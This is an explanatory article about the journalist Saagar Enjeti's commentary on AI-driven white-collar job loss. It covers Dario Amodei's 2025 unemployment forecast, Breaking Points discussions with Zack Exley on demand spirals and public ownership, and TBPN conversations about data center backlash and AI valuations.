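# Saagar Enjeti on AI, Job Loss and White-Collar Work

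## Who Saagar Enjeti is and the warning that set off the debate

Saagar Enjeti, born in Texas in 1992, is an American journalist and podcast host. He and Krystal Ball present Breaking Points, a political news show that often covers artificial intelligence, layoffs and the job market for graduates. The jobs at issue are mostly white-collar, meaning office and professional work such as coding, law, finance and consulting. Public debate over whether AI will take those jobs intensified sharply in May 2025, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a forecast with numbers and a deadline. Enjeti and Ball have since discussed that forecast on air.

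### Career, politics and the show

Enjeti's parents, immigrants from India, are both professors at Texas A&M University. He earned a degree in economics from George Washington University in 2014 and a master's in security policy from Georgetown in 2018. He began his media career at The Daily Caller, a conservative news site that Tucker Carlson owned at the time, and was its White House correspondent. He later co-hosted a podcast called The Realignment while a media fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. From 2019 to 2021 he and Ball hosted Rising, a web show produced by the Washington newspaper The Hill.

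Populism is politics that sets ordinary people against an elite that, according to populists, profits at their expense. Ball, a left populist, and Enjeti, a right populist, wrote a book about both forms, The Populist's Guide to 2020. In American politics, right populism combines conservative views on immigration and culture with a distrust of free trade and large corporations. That distrust separates Enjeti from the business wing of his own Republican Party. Right populists tend to judge an economic change by its effect on wages and steady jobs at home, not by profits alone. Enjeti has also had trouble with corporate employers himself. When he and Ball left The Hill in May 2021, they spoke of subtle pressure under its corporate umbrella and said they disliked working in a bureaucracy.

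Breaking Points launched on June 7, 2021. The show usually pairs a left-leaning host with a right-leaning populist, and the two argue over each story. Ball and Enjeti normally appear on Mondays, Tuesdays and Thursdays, and Ryan Grim and Emily Jashinsky appear on Wednesdays. On Fridays the hosts join from home, and since 2025 the producer Griffin Davis has moderated. A claim made on the show may therefore be Ball's or a guest's, and Enjeti may have been arguing against it.

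Most of the show's income comes from premium subscribers, with some from advertising on YouTube and in the podcast. It cost about $1 million a year to run in 2022, and its small crew is mostly part-time contractors. The hosts control what goes out. They have no corporate owner to protect when they attack an AI company, though they depend on an audience that pays for populist politics. In 2026 the YouTube channel had about 2.05 million subscribers and 1.2 billion views, and in March the show ranked 16th among podcasts on YouTube in the United States and 72nd on Spotify. It also won best political podcast at that year's iHeartPodcast Awards.

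### The forecast of May 2025

Amodei gave his warning in an interview that Axios published on May 28, 2025 in its *Behind the Curtain* column, under the headline "A white-collar bloodbath". He said that in the next one to five years, AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, which usually go to recent graduates, and push unemployment to 10–20%.

Amodei was 42 and had been vice president of research at OpenAI before he started Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The company had released Claude 4 the week before. He acknowledged that it was strange to warn the public about the technology he was building, but told Axios that AI makers had a duty to be honest about what was coming.

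Axios's reporters also wrote that they expected employers to stop opening new positions first, then stop refilling vacant ones, and only then replace current workers. All three steps are job displacement, which means the loss of existing jobs, or of openings that would have existed, because a machine does the work. The first two steps hurt graduates who would otherwise have been hired, without putting anyone out of a job.

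Amodei said that officials and AI companies should first stop "sugar-coating" the prospect of job losses, so that workers could prepare. He also expected new taxes "on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". He suggested a "token tax", under which AI companies would pay the government perhaps 3% of the revenue from each customer's use of a model, and the government would redistribute the money.

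Right-wing populists were interested in the subject from the first day. Axios also quoted Steve Bannon, the former Trump official who hosts the War Room podcast. He said that entry-level administrative, managerial and tech jobs for people under 30 would be "eviscerated", and predicted that the issue would be major in the 2028 presidential campaign.

Critics answered within days. CNN's senior business writer, quoted at length in Slashdot's *CNN Challenges Claim AI Will Eliminate Half of White-Collar Jobs*, called the forecast part of "the AI hype machine" and pointed out that Amodei "didn't cite any research or evidence for that 50% estimate". The same writer asked how the economy could boom if people without jobs could not afford to buy anything. That question draws on the idea of a demand spiral, in which layoffs cut spending, which cuts sales, which causes more layoffs. The entrepreneur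 Mark Cuban cited history in his objection, writing that the country once had more than two million secretaries and that new companies with new jobs would raise total employment this time as well.

The complaint about evidence is fair. Amodei offered Axios a judgment about where the technology was heading, with no study or calculation behind the figure of one half. Cuban's example is a good reply to anyone who thinks lost jobs are never replaced, but it does not address Amodei's main point, which was about speed. The layoffs that Axios listed beside the forecast add little support for it. Microsoft was cutting 6,000 people and Walmart 1,500. The security company CrowdStrike cut 500 and did cite AI, but a company can blame AI for layoffs it made for other reasons, a practice known as AI-washing.

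### What the forecast means in people

*The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) put the US labor force at 170.5 million people in November 2026, with 6.9 million unemployed, a rate of 4.0%. If the labor force stays the same size, Amodei's range works out as follows.

| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | Increase from November 2026 | Average monthly increase to May 2030 |
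|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% (November 2026) | 6.9 million | – | – |
| 10% | 17.1 million | 10.2 million | about 240,000 |
| 20% | 34.1 million | 27.2 million | about 650,000 |

One to five years from the interview means between May 28, 2026 and May 28, 2030. Unemployment was just above 4% when the first date passed, so the fastest version of the forecast was wrong. The second date is still almost three and a half years away.

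The two parts of the forecast also fit together less well than they seem to. If every additional unemployed person came from the lost half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and none of them found other work, the country would need to start with about 20 million such jobs to reach 10% unemployment. That is one in eight of all employed people. To reach 20%, it would need 54 million, a third of everyone at work, which is far more than the number of entry-level office jobs. Reaching 20% unemployment would therefore require something more, such as heavy losses among experienced staff or a demand spiral that spreads to shops and building sites.

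The unemployment rate is an imperfect measure of displacement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed only if they had no work, were available for it and had made specific efforts to find it in the previous four weeks. Workers who expect their employer to recall them are exempt from the search requirement. A graduate who stops applying for jobs therefore drops out of the figure, and one who takes a job in a café counts as employed.

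### How Amodei's position developed

On January 26, 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that it caused a great stir on social media. In it, Amodei repeated that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear in one to five years. He added that some readers had missed the time range and thought he meant that AI was already displacing jobs, "which I agree it is likely not". The essay does not repeat his unemployment range. It does give a figure of 10–20%, but for annual economic growth.

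His wording had also become looser. He sometimes wrote that AI would "displace" jobs and sometimes that it would "disrupt" them, and a disrupted job may still exist. Eight months after the interview, he repeated the period of one to five years without making clear whether it now ran from the later date. If it did, the period would end in January 2031 instead of May 2030.

What the essay added was an argument. Amodei began with farming, where machines at first made each farmer more productive and wages rose. Later they took over whole parts of the job, and people did more of what remained. Eventually they did almost everything, and farm workers moved to factories and then to offices. He would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following the same course, for four reasons:

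- **Speed.** In two years AI models had gone from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, and labor markets adjust slowly.
- **Breadth.** Finance, consulting and law ask for similar general abilities at entry level. A technology that disrupted one of them would leave the other two as refuges, but AI affects all three together, and it would also be good at many of the new jobs that normally replace old ones.
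- **Ability.** AI appears to advance from weaker to stronger performers across many tasks at once. Retraining may not help people whose difficulty is general, and Amodei feared an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".
- **Gaps.** Workers usually survive automation by doing the parts that the machine cannot. AI companies look for such weaknesses in each model and train the next one to remove them, often within months.

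The argument depends mostly on AI's breadth, since Amodei conceded that speed only makes the transition more painful and does not prevent a recovery. Some object that businesses adopt new tools slowly. Amodei replied that he had already allowed for this, because he expected AI capable of most jobs in well under five years and the longer range left time for adoption. Others invoke comparative advantage, the principle that people can still gain by specializing in what they do least badly, even if AI is better at everything. Amodei answered that when a machine is thousands of times more productive, the small costs of dealing with a human could wipe out the gain, and that wages could be very low even where work remained. These are serious arguments for expecting a large shock, but the figure of one half does not follow from them.

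He again called for higher taxes, either general ones or ones aimed at AI companies. By his own numbers, the token tax would cover little. In the essay he imagined AI companies, chipmakers and the firms that build on them earning about $3 trillion a year. Three percent of that is $90 billion, or roughly $3,300 a year for each of the 27 million additional people out of work at 20% unemployment.

By spring Amodei sounded more hopeful. On May 5, 2026, at an Anthropic event on financial services, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which then expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, took this as a change of narrative. The idea draws on the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines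 led Britain to burn more coal. Higher productivity protects jobs only if customers want much more of the product. If output per worker rises tenfold and sales rise fivefold, a firm needs half its staff. Amodei's message had also changed less than it seemed, since he had used the same 90% example in January, as the middle stage of the farming story, and in May he again warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption".

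In June, Amodei repeated the warning more carefully in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote of a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite all efforts to prevent it, and denied that he was trying to be a "prophet of doom". He proposed better government statistics, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paying job. If demand for labor fell permanently, he would move to a universal basic income. He also thought local opposition to data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models and use large amounts of electricity, was largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI.

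Alongside the essay, Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which sets out proposals in three tiers, for unemployment of roughly 5%, of 10%, and at unprecedented levels. The first tier is close to present conditions, since 5% would mean only 1.7 million more unemployed people than in November 2026. At 10%, the bottom of Amodei's 2025 range, the company's priority is expanded unemployment insurance. President Donald Trump told reporters on June 10 that he would soon meet AI executives to talk about "giving back something to the public", according to Fortune (2026).

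Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, was calmer than his chief executive. In July, McCrory wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*. Part of his case was that unemployment had not worsened among workers more exposed to AI, relative to the rest. Exposure measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. If he is right, the whole rise that Amodei described would have to happen between July 2027 and May 2030, and reaching even the 10% figure would take about 300,000 more unemployed people every month.

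In September Anthropic outlined how the US job market could change under three levels of AI disruption. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, put the headline loss at one in five within four years. That share is smaller than the half Amodei warned of, but it covers all white-collar jobs, including those of people well into their careers.

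## What he has said on Breaking Points

Enjeti's views on AI and jobs are on record in two segments of the show, one from about November 13, 2025 and one from May 14, 2026. No recording or transcript has turned up of him reacting to Amodei's forecast in the days after it. Software transcribed both segments without marking who speaks, and it spells his first name "Sagar" or, occasionally, "soccer". The speakers use each other's names often enough that it is usually clear who is talking.

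### November 2025: a crash that costs jobs

Breaking Points' *WH REFUSES To Publish Job Loss Data* opened with White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt's statement that the October jobs report would probably never come out because of the government shutdown. Enjeti was not much troubled by the missing data, saying that the only figure that mattered was consumer sentiment. Consumers were calling this the worst economy in 20 years, he said, and "OK, I believe them." He thought they felt this way because of the cost of housing, health care, childcare and groceries. This populist way of reading the economy is of little help in judging AI's effect on jobs, because a survey of consumer sentiment cannot separate the effects of job losses to software from those of rising rents.

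When he turned to AI, Enjeti discussed whether it could earn enough to justify the investment. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had just sold $5.8 billion of shares in the chipmaker Nvidia to help pay for its commitments to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Enjeti accepted that OpenAI was a real business with about $20 billion of revenue a year, but complained that investors had priced it for ten years of exponential growth. He cited a JP Morgan estimate that AI investments would need $650 billion of revenue every year to return 10%, which works out at $34.72 a month from every iPhone user. "It's just not gonna happen," he said, predicting "an epic crash".

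He then explained how a crash would reach ordinary workers. In 2008, he said, the bankers stayed rich, while people who had nothing to do with mortgage securities lost their jobs because their employers could no longer borrow. He said life insurers and pension funds now had money in AI too. On this account, people would lose their jobs because investors had believed in AI too much, even if it replaced no workers.

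Ball agreed that there was a bubble and thought it "vastly worse than the dot-com" one, whereas Enjeti had pointed out that today's AI companies earn real revenue. Her greatest fear was that the technology would work. She believed that executives wanted "no workforce whatsoever", cited a warning from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that most jobs could disappear within 10 to 20 years, and hoped that progress would stall. Enjeti was less worried about the product itself. He used ChatGPT for personal finance, often caught it in errors, and had no objection to "a better math machine" at a sensible price. Ball also said that chatbots had barely improved since they first appeared, but the progress in coding that Amodei described two months later suggests she was wrong.

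Toward the end, Ball brought up a New Yorker article about young people who cannot start their careers. It described a consultant who automated his own job while helping client companies automate their work. Ball said employers were hiring fewer graduates because they assumed AI would soon do the work, although they had not yet figured out how, and because tariffs had made them cautious anyway. She asked what would happen to a workforce in which nobody did the junior tasks.

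The reply is almost certainly Enjeti's, since only the two of them were talking. He said that all entry-level work is "scut" work and that its purpose is "to acclimatize to the workplace" rather than to gain skill. In his account, a 22-year-old learns how to write an email and how adults behave at work, watches colleagues do harder things, and slowly gets some responsibility. He put that at 95% of the value, which was plainly an off-the-cuff figure.

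This is his most distinctive point about white-collar work. A company that gives its spreadsheet work to AI saves a junior salary at once but finds out only years later that it has trained no one for senior posts. Each company can also hope that its competitors will do the training. But the argument also helps explain why graduates are so exposed. If their early work is worth little in itself, employers have been paying mostly for what recruits might become, which is an easy expense to cut in an uncertain year.

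### Layoffs and graduates in early 2026

On February 27, 2026, Breaking Points covered Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, which had fired 40% of its staff. The episode, *2/27/26* (2026), was labeled "1st AI Mass Layoff". Ball said the stock market's enthusiasm for the cuts sent a strong signal to other companies. Enjeti seems to have been away. The speakers are Ball, Grim and Davis, one of whom joked at the start that the panel ran from center-left to left. A machine-written summary of the episode nevertheless attributes a quotation to Enjeti, which is a reason to distrust such summaries.

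The April 16 episode, *4/16/26* (Breaking Points, 2026), had "College Grads Screwed" in its title. The guest was Noam Scheiber, whose book *Mutiny* describes radicalized college-educated workers who are organizing unions. Three weeks earlier, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had predicted that unemployment among new graduates would reach 35% within two years, according to Munis's *New college grad unemployment will spike to 35% in 2 years* (2026). The episode's listing names Enjeti as a co-host, but the thesis about radicalized graduates is Scheiber's. Breaking Points also continued to cover the bubble that year, inviting the journalist Derek Thompson to discuss it.

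### Lake Tahoe's electricity

The fullest discussion came in Breaking Points' *5/14/26* (2026), whose guest was Zack Exley, a former senior adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders and the founder of a think tank called New Consensus. The interview began with data centers, and the hosts played a clip of Tucker Carlson arguing with the investor Kevin O'Leary, who wants to build a $15 billion data center in rural Utah. O'Leary said local people wanted it, citing a unanimous vote by three county commissioners. Carlson asked how hard it could be for large companies to win over three commissioners.

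Enjeti then appears to have raised the case of Lake Tahoe, where nearly 50,000 people had heard that their utility would stop providing them power and send it to data centers instead. He asked how this could happen in an American state without citizens having any say.

The case is real, though he described it too starkly. NV Energy, the company that is pulling out, is a wholesale supplier that sells power to Liberty Utilities. Carollo reported in *Nevada utility to Lake Tahoe* that Liberty serves 49,000 customers around the lake and needs a new source for 75% of its electricity after May 2027. Liberty asked California regulators in March for permission to seek replacement contracts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Expansion Threatens Power Supply for 50,000 Lake Tahoe Residents* (2026). NV Energy has said that data centers are driving "unprecedented" demand, but a spokesperson also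 told the Tahoe Daily Tribune, in *Data centers and energy suppliers*, that Liberty was always expected to find its own supply eventually. Techstrong.it reported that the utilities insist nobody will lose power outright. Residents are therefore more at risk of higher bills, as Liberty looks for new power in a tight market, than of a blackout.

Enjeti's question is still valid after these corrections, because the affected customers live in California and can't vote for or against the officials trying to attract data centers to Nevada, where their supplier is based. Exley answered that this was simply how the economic system worked, and that people everywhere had very little say in such decisions. He supported the local protests but called data centers "kind of a distraction" from the larger danger, the end of most paid work.

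### Exley's argument and the hosts' objections

Exley said AI will be able to do the job of anyone who could work from home during the pandemic. A host, probably Ball, played devil's advocate, saying that many people on the left think such claims are marketing, because AI companies can justify their valuations only by promising to replace human labor. Exley agreed that the valuations made no sense, since he regards AI as a commodity that many firms can supply. Enjeti had said something similar in November. But Exley was confident in the technology because he used it every day. He said that for $100 a month, one AI did the work of a team of ten and finished in days what would once have taken a year.

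Exley named two remaining obstacles, poor memory and clumsy control of a computer screen. His own AI agent could tell him about any part of history but could not click a "submit" button. He considered both problems mundane. Exley (2026) had predicted in March, in *Why Capitalism Can't Survive AI, Part 1*, that they would be effectively solved by the end of the year. On the show two months later, he said they might take "a couple of years or maybe a few years".

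The host's objection does not refute him, because a claim that helps raise valuations can still be true. But his evidence is thin. He has managed software teams and knows that work well, but one person's productivity does not show that a whole company could run without staff. Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* cites two opposing views from technology executives. Aaron Levie of Box argued that the "last mile" of human labor will resist automation, and James Manyika of Google explained that a task is much easier to automate than a job.

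Exley grants Cuban's point that new companies brought new jobs in the past. The car put stable hands out of work but created motels, filling stations and suburbs, which needed workers. But he argues that the companies AI makes possible will use it for coding, sales and customer service from their first day. On the show, he compared office workers to horses, which got no new work once engines could do everything they did.

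A company that keeps its staff out of kindness will then have higher costs than its competitors and lose its customers to them. Each employer gains from its own layoffs, but the lost spending hurts all businesses. Exley calls the result capitalism running out of customers. Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes and AI* discusses an economics paper that treats this as a negative externality, a cost that a firm imposes on others, and proposes a tax to correct it.

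Given how much of the economy already depends on spending by the rich, a host then asked, "Do they actually need us all?" Exley replied that the top 20% account for more than half of all consumption, and that these are the professionals whom AI will replace first. This is a good answer for people who earn salaries but a weaker one for people who live on what they own, whom Exley addressed with a thought experiment. If the owners moved to New Zealand with their factories and data centers and left everyone else to starve, he said, they might survive, but they would have built a small socialist economy for themselves, and capitalism would be over anyway.

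### The demand spiral in numbers

The damage from the lost spending depends on how many further jobs each layoff eliminates. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 workers who earn $60,000 each, a person who loses a job spends $30,000 a year less at local businesses, and every $60,000 of lost sales eliminates one more job. If AI displaces 500 people, 5% of the workforce, sales fall by $15 million and another 250 people lose their jobs. Their cutbacks then eliminate 125 more. In the right-hand column, the government pays each unemployed person $20,000 a year, all of which they spend, so each cuts spending by only $10,000.

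| Jobs lost | No support | With $20,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| To AI | 500 | 500 |
| First round of lost spending | 250 | 83 |
| Second round | 125 | 14 |
| Third round | 63 | 2 |
| All later rounds | 62 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 |

Without support, the spiral doubles the initial job losses and then fades, because each round is half the size of the one before. If each lost job destroys a fraction *r* of another, the total is the first loss divided by 1 − *r*. Exley writes in *Why Capitalism Can't Survive AI, Part 2* that a direct loss of 5% could grow to 15% or 20%. That assumes *r* is between two-thirds and three-quarters, but he offers no evidence for this. A demand spiral stops on its own if *r* is below one, although he writes that it "doesn't stop on its own". His stronger point is that AI would keep improving, so a new wave of layoffs would arrive before the last one had settled.

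Public spending is the best-tested way to break the spiral. The American economy lost 22.5 million jobs in the first five weeks of the pandemic, more than any single estimate of AI job losses that the labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards has seen. In Pitchfork Economics' *AI Job Loss Is Real. The Catastrophe Is Optional*, Edwards credits unemployment support and cash payments with getting workers through and helping the labor market recover. Exley draws the opposite lesson. He argues that stimulus worked because everyone expected the pandemic to end, so businesses held on and even invested. If everyone knows that the jobs are gone for good, people will save what they receive and companies will not hire. The pandemic shows that government can replace lost income quickly, but not that new jobs would appear, because most people were waiting for old ones to reopen.

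Exley calculates in *Why Capitalism Can't Survive AI, Part 3* that it would cost the government $6 trillion a year to replace the incomes of the top quarter of earners, 46 million people at about $130,000 each. Federal revenue is $4.4 trillion, and all corporate profits together are $4.3 trillion. The sum is correct, but it assumes that the state would replace every salary in full. Paying the same people a flat $20,000 each would cost $920 billion, but a large part of their spending would still be lost.

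He adds that money would leave circulation even at very high tax rates. If the government hands out $100 and people spend it, a 90% tax recovers $90 and the business owner keeps $10. The government then has only $90 to hand out the next time, and $81 the time after that. To fill the gap it would have to print money, which Exley says would cause accelerating inflation. But the $10 leaves circulation only if the owner neither spends nor lends it. If it does sit idle, printing another $10 just brings spending back to $100, which is no reason for inflation to accelerate.

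Lower prices might also limit the damage. In the imaginary town, employers save $30 million in wages, less whatever the AI costs. If they keep the money as profit, the government can tax it. If competition forces them to cut prices, as Exley expects, customers have more left to spend on other things, so he can't also treat the money as gone. Still, cheaper software and legal advice would not reduce anyone's mortgage, and the extra spending creates jobs only where businesses still need people.

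So a lasting recovery depends on new kinds of work. Mason explains in *Will AI destroy capitalism* that, according to conventional economics, this work will be in services that people provide to each other, but wonders how much of it would be paid. Exley admits that people will go on valuing each other but denies that this will give them wages.

### How Enjeti responded

Exley's remedy was public ownership. He expects AI companies to fail along with their customers, and he wants the government to buy their data centers cheaply instead of bailing the companies out. He assured Enjeti that he was not talking about expropriation. Enjeti replied, "I don't know why you thought I could be opposed to that," and added that he basically wanted something "authoritarian", though the transcript garbles the rest of the phrase. He was joking, and the remark doesn't commit him to a position. The idea was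 not limited to the left. In another Breaking Points episode that year, the reporter Jeff Stein discussed a Trump administration proposal for the government to take a stake in AI companies.

Only Exley predicted that capitalism will run out of customers. Ball told him that his work was extremely important. The other host, who must be Enjeti, called it "very provocative" and said, "I gotta think about it more." Earlier in the episode, in a discussion of credit card debt, Enjeti said that people tend to expect one big moment like 2008, but he saw a "slow grinding thing" in which life got more expensive every year and nothing ever broke. That is very different from Exley's sudden collapse, and from the epic crash that Enjeti himself had predicted six months before.

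## What he has told a technology audience

Two months after the interview with Exley, Enjeti discussed AI and jobs with people much closer to the industry, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, who host TBPN, a live weekday talk show about technology and business. Many of its guests are founders and investors, and AI companies advertise on it. Enjeti first appeared in October 2025 and returned that December and several times in 2026. The hosts like him but often disagree with him, so he has had to explain parts of his position that he leaves vague on his own show.

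### July 2026: the fear of losing a job

On July 15, 2026, the day of TBPN's *Stripe x PayPal, Codex Micro, Saagar Enjeti Joins* (2026), President Trump posted a defense of data centers, calling them one of the biggest driving forces for future jobs and accusing New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, of stopping them for political reasons. The post ended with an appeal to competition with China. Enjeti suspected that someone from Silicon Valley had given Trump the China argument and doubted it would win people over. Hays said most people would rather lose the AI race to China than lose their own job. Enjeti agreed, adding, "Lose the race for what? For me to be unemployed." The website that hosts the transcript wrongly credits Hays's remark to Enjeti.

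Enjeti then said that Sam Altman of OpenAI and other executives had stopped predicting mass unemployment and were saying they had misspoken a year earlier. He thought this came too late, because the warning had become "a rock solid belief" among the public, whether or not it was true. His description fits Altman better than Amodei, who had written only a month earlier of a "decent possibility" of lasting job loss.

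Hays answered with the optimistic case, saying that companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes, while the new businesses and building projects AI has brought are real. He added that Altman now believed AI had created more jobs than it had destroyed. Enjeti replied that whether the employer was lying "doesn't really matter to the person who lost their job". He said people feel they have no control over their lives, and when a data center goes up nearby, they think its purpose is to get them fired.

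That explains the anger well but is a poor guide to what would help. If an employer cuts staff because sales are weak and then blames AI, blocking a data center will not save the next person's job. In July, Enjeti did not give his own estimate of how many jobs AI would eliminate.

### Who gains and who pays

Enjeti says the gains from AI go to technology companies, their investors and, lately, the president. He understood at Trump's inauguration that technology executives needed Trump, but did not foresee how much Trump would come to depend on them. By July, he said, their companies' spending on data centers was propping up the whole stock market amid tariffs and expensive oil. He said a few landowners also do well, and had read about some 20 people in Pennsylvania who sold land for a total of $580 million.

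Enjeti told the hosts in October that data centers burden the people who live near them, according to the machine-written summary in TBPN Digest's *Saagar Enjeti* (2025). He said data centers used 40% of Virginia's electricity and about a third of Oregon's, and that rural households were competing with them for power from an aging grid. Construction workers and specialist tradespeople earn money while a site is being built, he said, but the community gets few other jobs. He compared this with Amazon, whose warehouses made it the country's second-largest employer even as it planned to eliminate or avoid creating hundreds of thousands of jobs.

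The summary also mentions power bills that rose by up to 267%. Bloomberg had published that number a few weeks earlier, but it measured the rise in wholesale electricity prices near data centers over five years. Wholesale power is only one part of a household's bill, so few families can have seen an increase that large.

Enjeti lives in Northern Virginia, which he calls the data center capital of America. In July he described a site there that could not get its promised grid connection and instead ran generators so loud that neighbors put Plexiglas over their windows. He also recalled local real-estate agents using the excitement over Amazon's second headquarters to sell houses before much of the project stalled. He said that after experiences like these, people do not believe promises of future tax revenue.

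Hays proposed that developers pay local residents directly, perhaps $500 a month. Enjeti called this a very good idea, because people would see what they were getting and the developer would have to show that the project made money. The payments would cost $30 million a year in a town of 5,000, which a multibillion-dollar project might afford. In Prince William County, Virginia, where TBPN Digest reports overwhelming opposition to further building, paying nearly half a million residents would cost about $2.9 billion a year. The payments would also not reach the other people he worries about, such as a junior accountant in Chicago who lost a job to software running in Virginia.

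The same concern led Enjeti to criticize David Sacks, the investor who was advising the White House on AI. Sacks had argued that the American economy needed AI to grow at all. According to the digest, Enjeti thought this was terrible politics because voters would hear it as a request to help the economy grow so that they could lose their jobs.

He does not really dispute the premise. In February, he said in TBPN's *SaaSpocalypse Cancelled, Palantir’s $17M Jet Bill, WBD x Netflix Latest* (2026) that growth came from AI and from health workers who look after older Americans. Sacks also has a reasonable case, since building data centers creates work now, whatever the software does later, and a larger economy could pay for more support. But without a commitment to share the money, that growth is worth little to someone who expects to be laid off.

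### The backlash he predicted

According to TBPN's episode notes, Enjeti expected in October 2025 that anger over electricity would become a national issue by 2026, and that left and right would unite against unchecked technological growth. Senator Bernie Sanders had just called for the breakup of OpenAI. Enjeti believed the socialist left and the populist right were reaching the same position by different routes. On the right, he expected Tucker Carlson to lead the attack, and Marjorie Taylor Greene and Senator Josh Hawley to follow.

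By February he was telling TBPN that the revolt was "already happening", in Republican states as well as Democratic ones. He described town hall meetings in Oklahoma where people waited until four in the morning to speak and brought children carrying signs. Some had read that Chinese companies could build AI with far less computing power, and asked what would stop a developer from abandoning the site once the technology changed, a sensible question for a town that may have to pay for new power lines. According to notes from TBPN, he called in the spring for a democratic process to approve such projects, with more transparency and local input.

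Events soon supported the forecast. Latitude Media's *Data centers have a Texas sized energy problem* reported that Hochul paused approvals of data centers above 50 megawatts for a year. Then Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered regulators to freeze new grid connections while they audited every waiting project's water use, power demand and tax breaks. A 50-megawatt site running constantly uses about as much electricity as 40,000 American homes, nearly as many as there are customers around Lake Tahoe. Carlson's argument with Kevin O'Leary in May also fits Enjeti's expectations.

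Neither order is a full moratorium. Hochul's does not affect projects that already have permits, and it exempts hospitals, universities and the back offices of financial firms. Abbott's instructs regulators but is not a law. Public opinion is clearer. Coogan, who does not oppose data centers, said in July that he believed the polls and that anyone could confirm them by asking strangers on the street.

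Enjeti was right about the timing and about both parties, but the alliance looks different from the one he described. Hochul is not a socialist and Abbott is a conventional pro-business Republican, so the backlash has spread well beyond the populists. Trump, whom many right populists support, has sided against it. Stopping a building takes much less agreement than deciding who should own AI or who should support the people it displaces.

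The opponents may also be wrong about the harm. Andy Masley argues that data centers don't use an especially large amount of resources. In a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Bateman and Masley (2026) compared ChatGPT prompts with microwaving a burrito and discussed a bestselling book that had overestimated AI's water use a thousandfold. An interviewee in Faster, Please!'s *Data center distortions* blamed most of the rise in residential electricity prices on maintaining and upgrading local distribution networks, and called real prices "still quite flat" across the country. The interviewee also feared that a one-year pause would scare off investors in a field where a year is a long time.

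These arguments work best against claims about the whole country. One prompt may use very little power, but a cluster of data centers can strain a county's grid or keep nearby residents awake. Where that is the problem, the solution is to make developers pay for their own power supply. Enjeti told TBPN that he would support a rule requiring developers to build that supply, but he did not think it would end the revolt. He said people object to AI in general because they do not believe it does anything for them. Hays answered that everyone he asked outside the industry had a good story about using it. Enjeti called that a "very white collar kind of bias" and told him to think of a truck driver reading about self-driving vehicles.

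### Doubts about the product

Enjeti has doubts about what AI does for people. In October, according to TBPN Digest, he said the uses he had come across were meeting summaries at the consulting firm Accenture, slightly better research tools and improved web search. He thought AI companies were competing for the same screen time and advertising money as Google's AdWords business in 2002 and 2003, but share prices reminded him of 1999. He worried about suppliers who finance their customers' purchases, as the network equipment maker Cisco had done before its collapse, and about a retirement system that depended on one industry.

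He was milder in December, when he told TBPN that he now thought AI would most likely turn out like the credit card, which made payments easier and created wealth without changing anything drastically. He said he had stolen the comparison from Coogan, who had raised it as a possibility on Enjeti's previous visit. Coogan cited data from the payments company Ramp showing that 55% of businesses did not pay for AI and that adoption was leveling off. Enjeti agreed that many firms would get AI through other products, but said this "doesn't justify the valuations".

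He had not changed his mind about the product by July. He said that two inventions had amazed him in 20 years, the iPhone 4 and Tesla's self-driving software, and that AI still had nothing comparable, though it might help "some of the spreadsheet jockeys". The hosts had greeted him with a spoof betting site about him, and Hays pointed out that they had built it with a single prompt to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Enjeti had laughed at the site until he could hardly breathe, but he replied that his car had just driven him for 12 hours and the site had not.

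His example undermines his point, because Tesla's software is also AI, and the kind that could put the truck drivers he mentioned in February out of work. He seems to value AI when it does something physical for him and to overlook it when it does office work, which is strange in a discussion of white-collar jobs.

Mukund Jha, another guest on the July episode of TBPN, described that kind of use. He runs Emergent, whose AI lets business owners build their own software by describing what they want. Almost 80% of its users have no technical background, and many had been running their companies on email, WhatsApp and spreadsheets. Emergent had 200,000 customers and revenue of more than $100 million a year, or more than $500 per customer. Jha has a product to sell, but people do not usually keep paying for software that does nothing for them. A shopkeeper who could never afford a programmer also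 does not put one out of work by using it. Jha expected employment to rise for now, because cheaper software increases demand for it, but acknowledged that this could change as AI became more powerful.

Freelancers may already have lost work to AI. According to the machine-written summary of the February episode of TBPN, shares in Fiverr, an online marketplace for small freelance jobs, had fallen 96% in five years as businesses moved their spending to AI tools. AI cannot have caused the whole fall, since the five years began well before ChatGPT. If it caused part of the fall, some customers found AI useful enough to stop paying freelancers.

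### Can a modest product destroy jobs?

In December, Coogan said that talk of AI doom had faded over the past year. Enjeti disagreed, noting that Elon Musk had just told Joe Rogan that people would never have to work again. Enjeti denied being a doomer and said he expected AI's effect to be closer to that of the credit card. But he added, "I can't help but take them all a little bit seriously", because these were the richest and most powerful people in the world.

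Hype can cause job losses by itself. Hays explained in the same conversation that executives tell investors a frightening story because anyone who believes that half of office work will disappear wants to own the company responsible. An employer who believes this story may stop hiring before the software is ready. But a firm that still needs the work done will eventually have to hire again, so these losses should be partly temporary. The crash Enjeti predicted on Breaking Points in November, which had not come by July, would also destroy jobs without AI replacing anyone.

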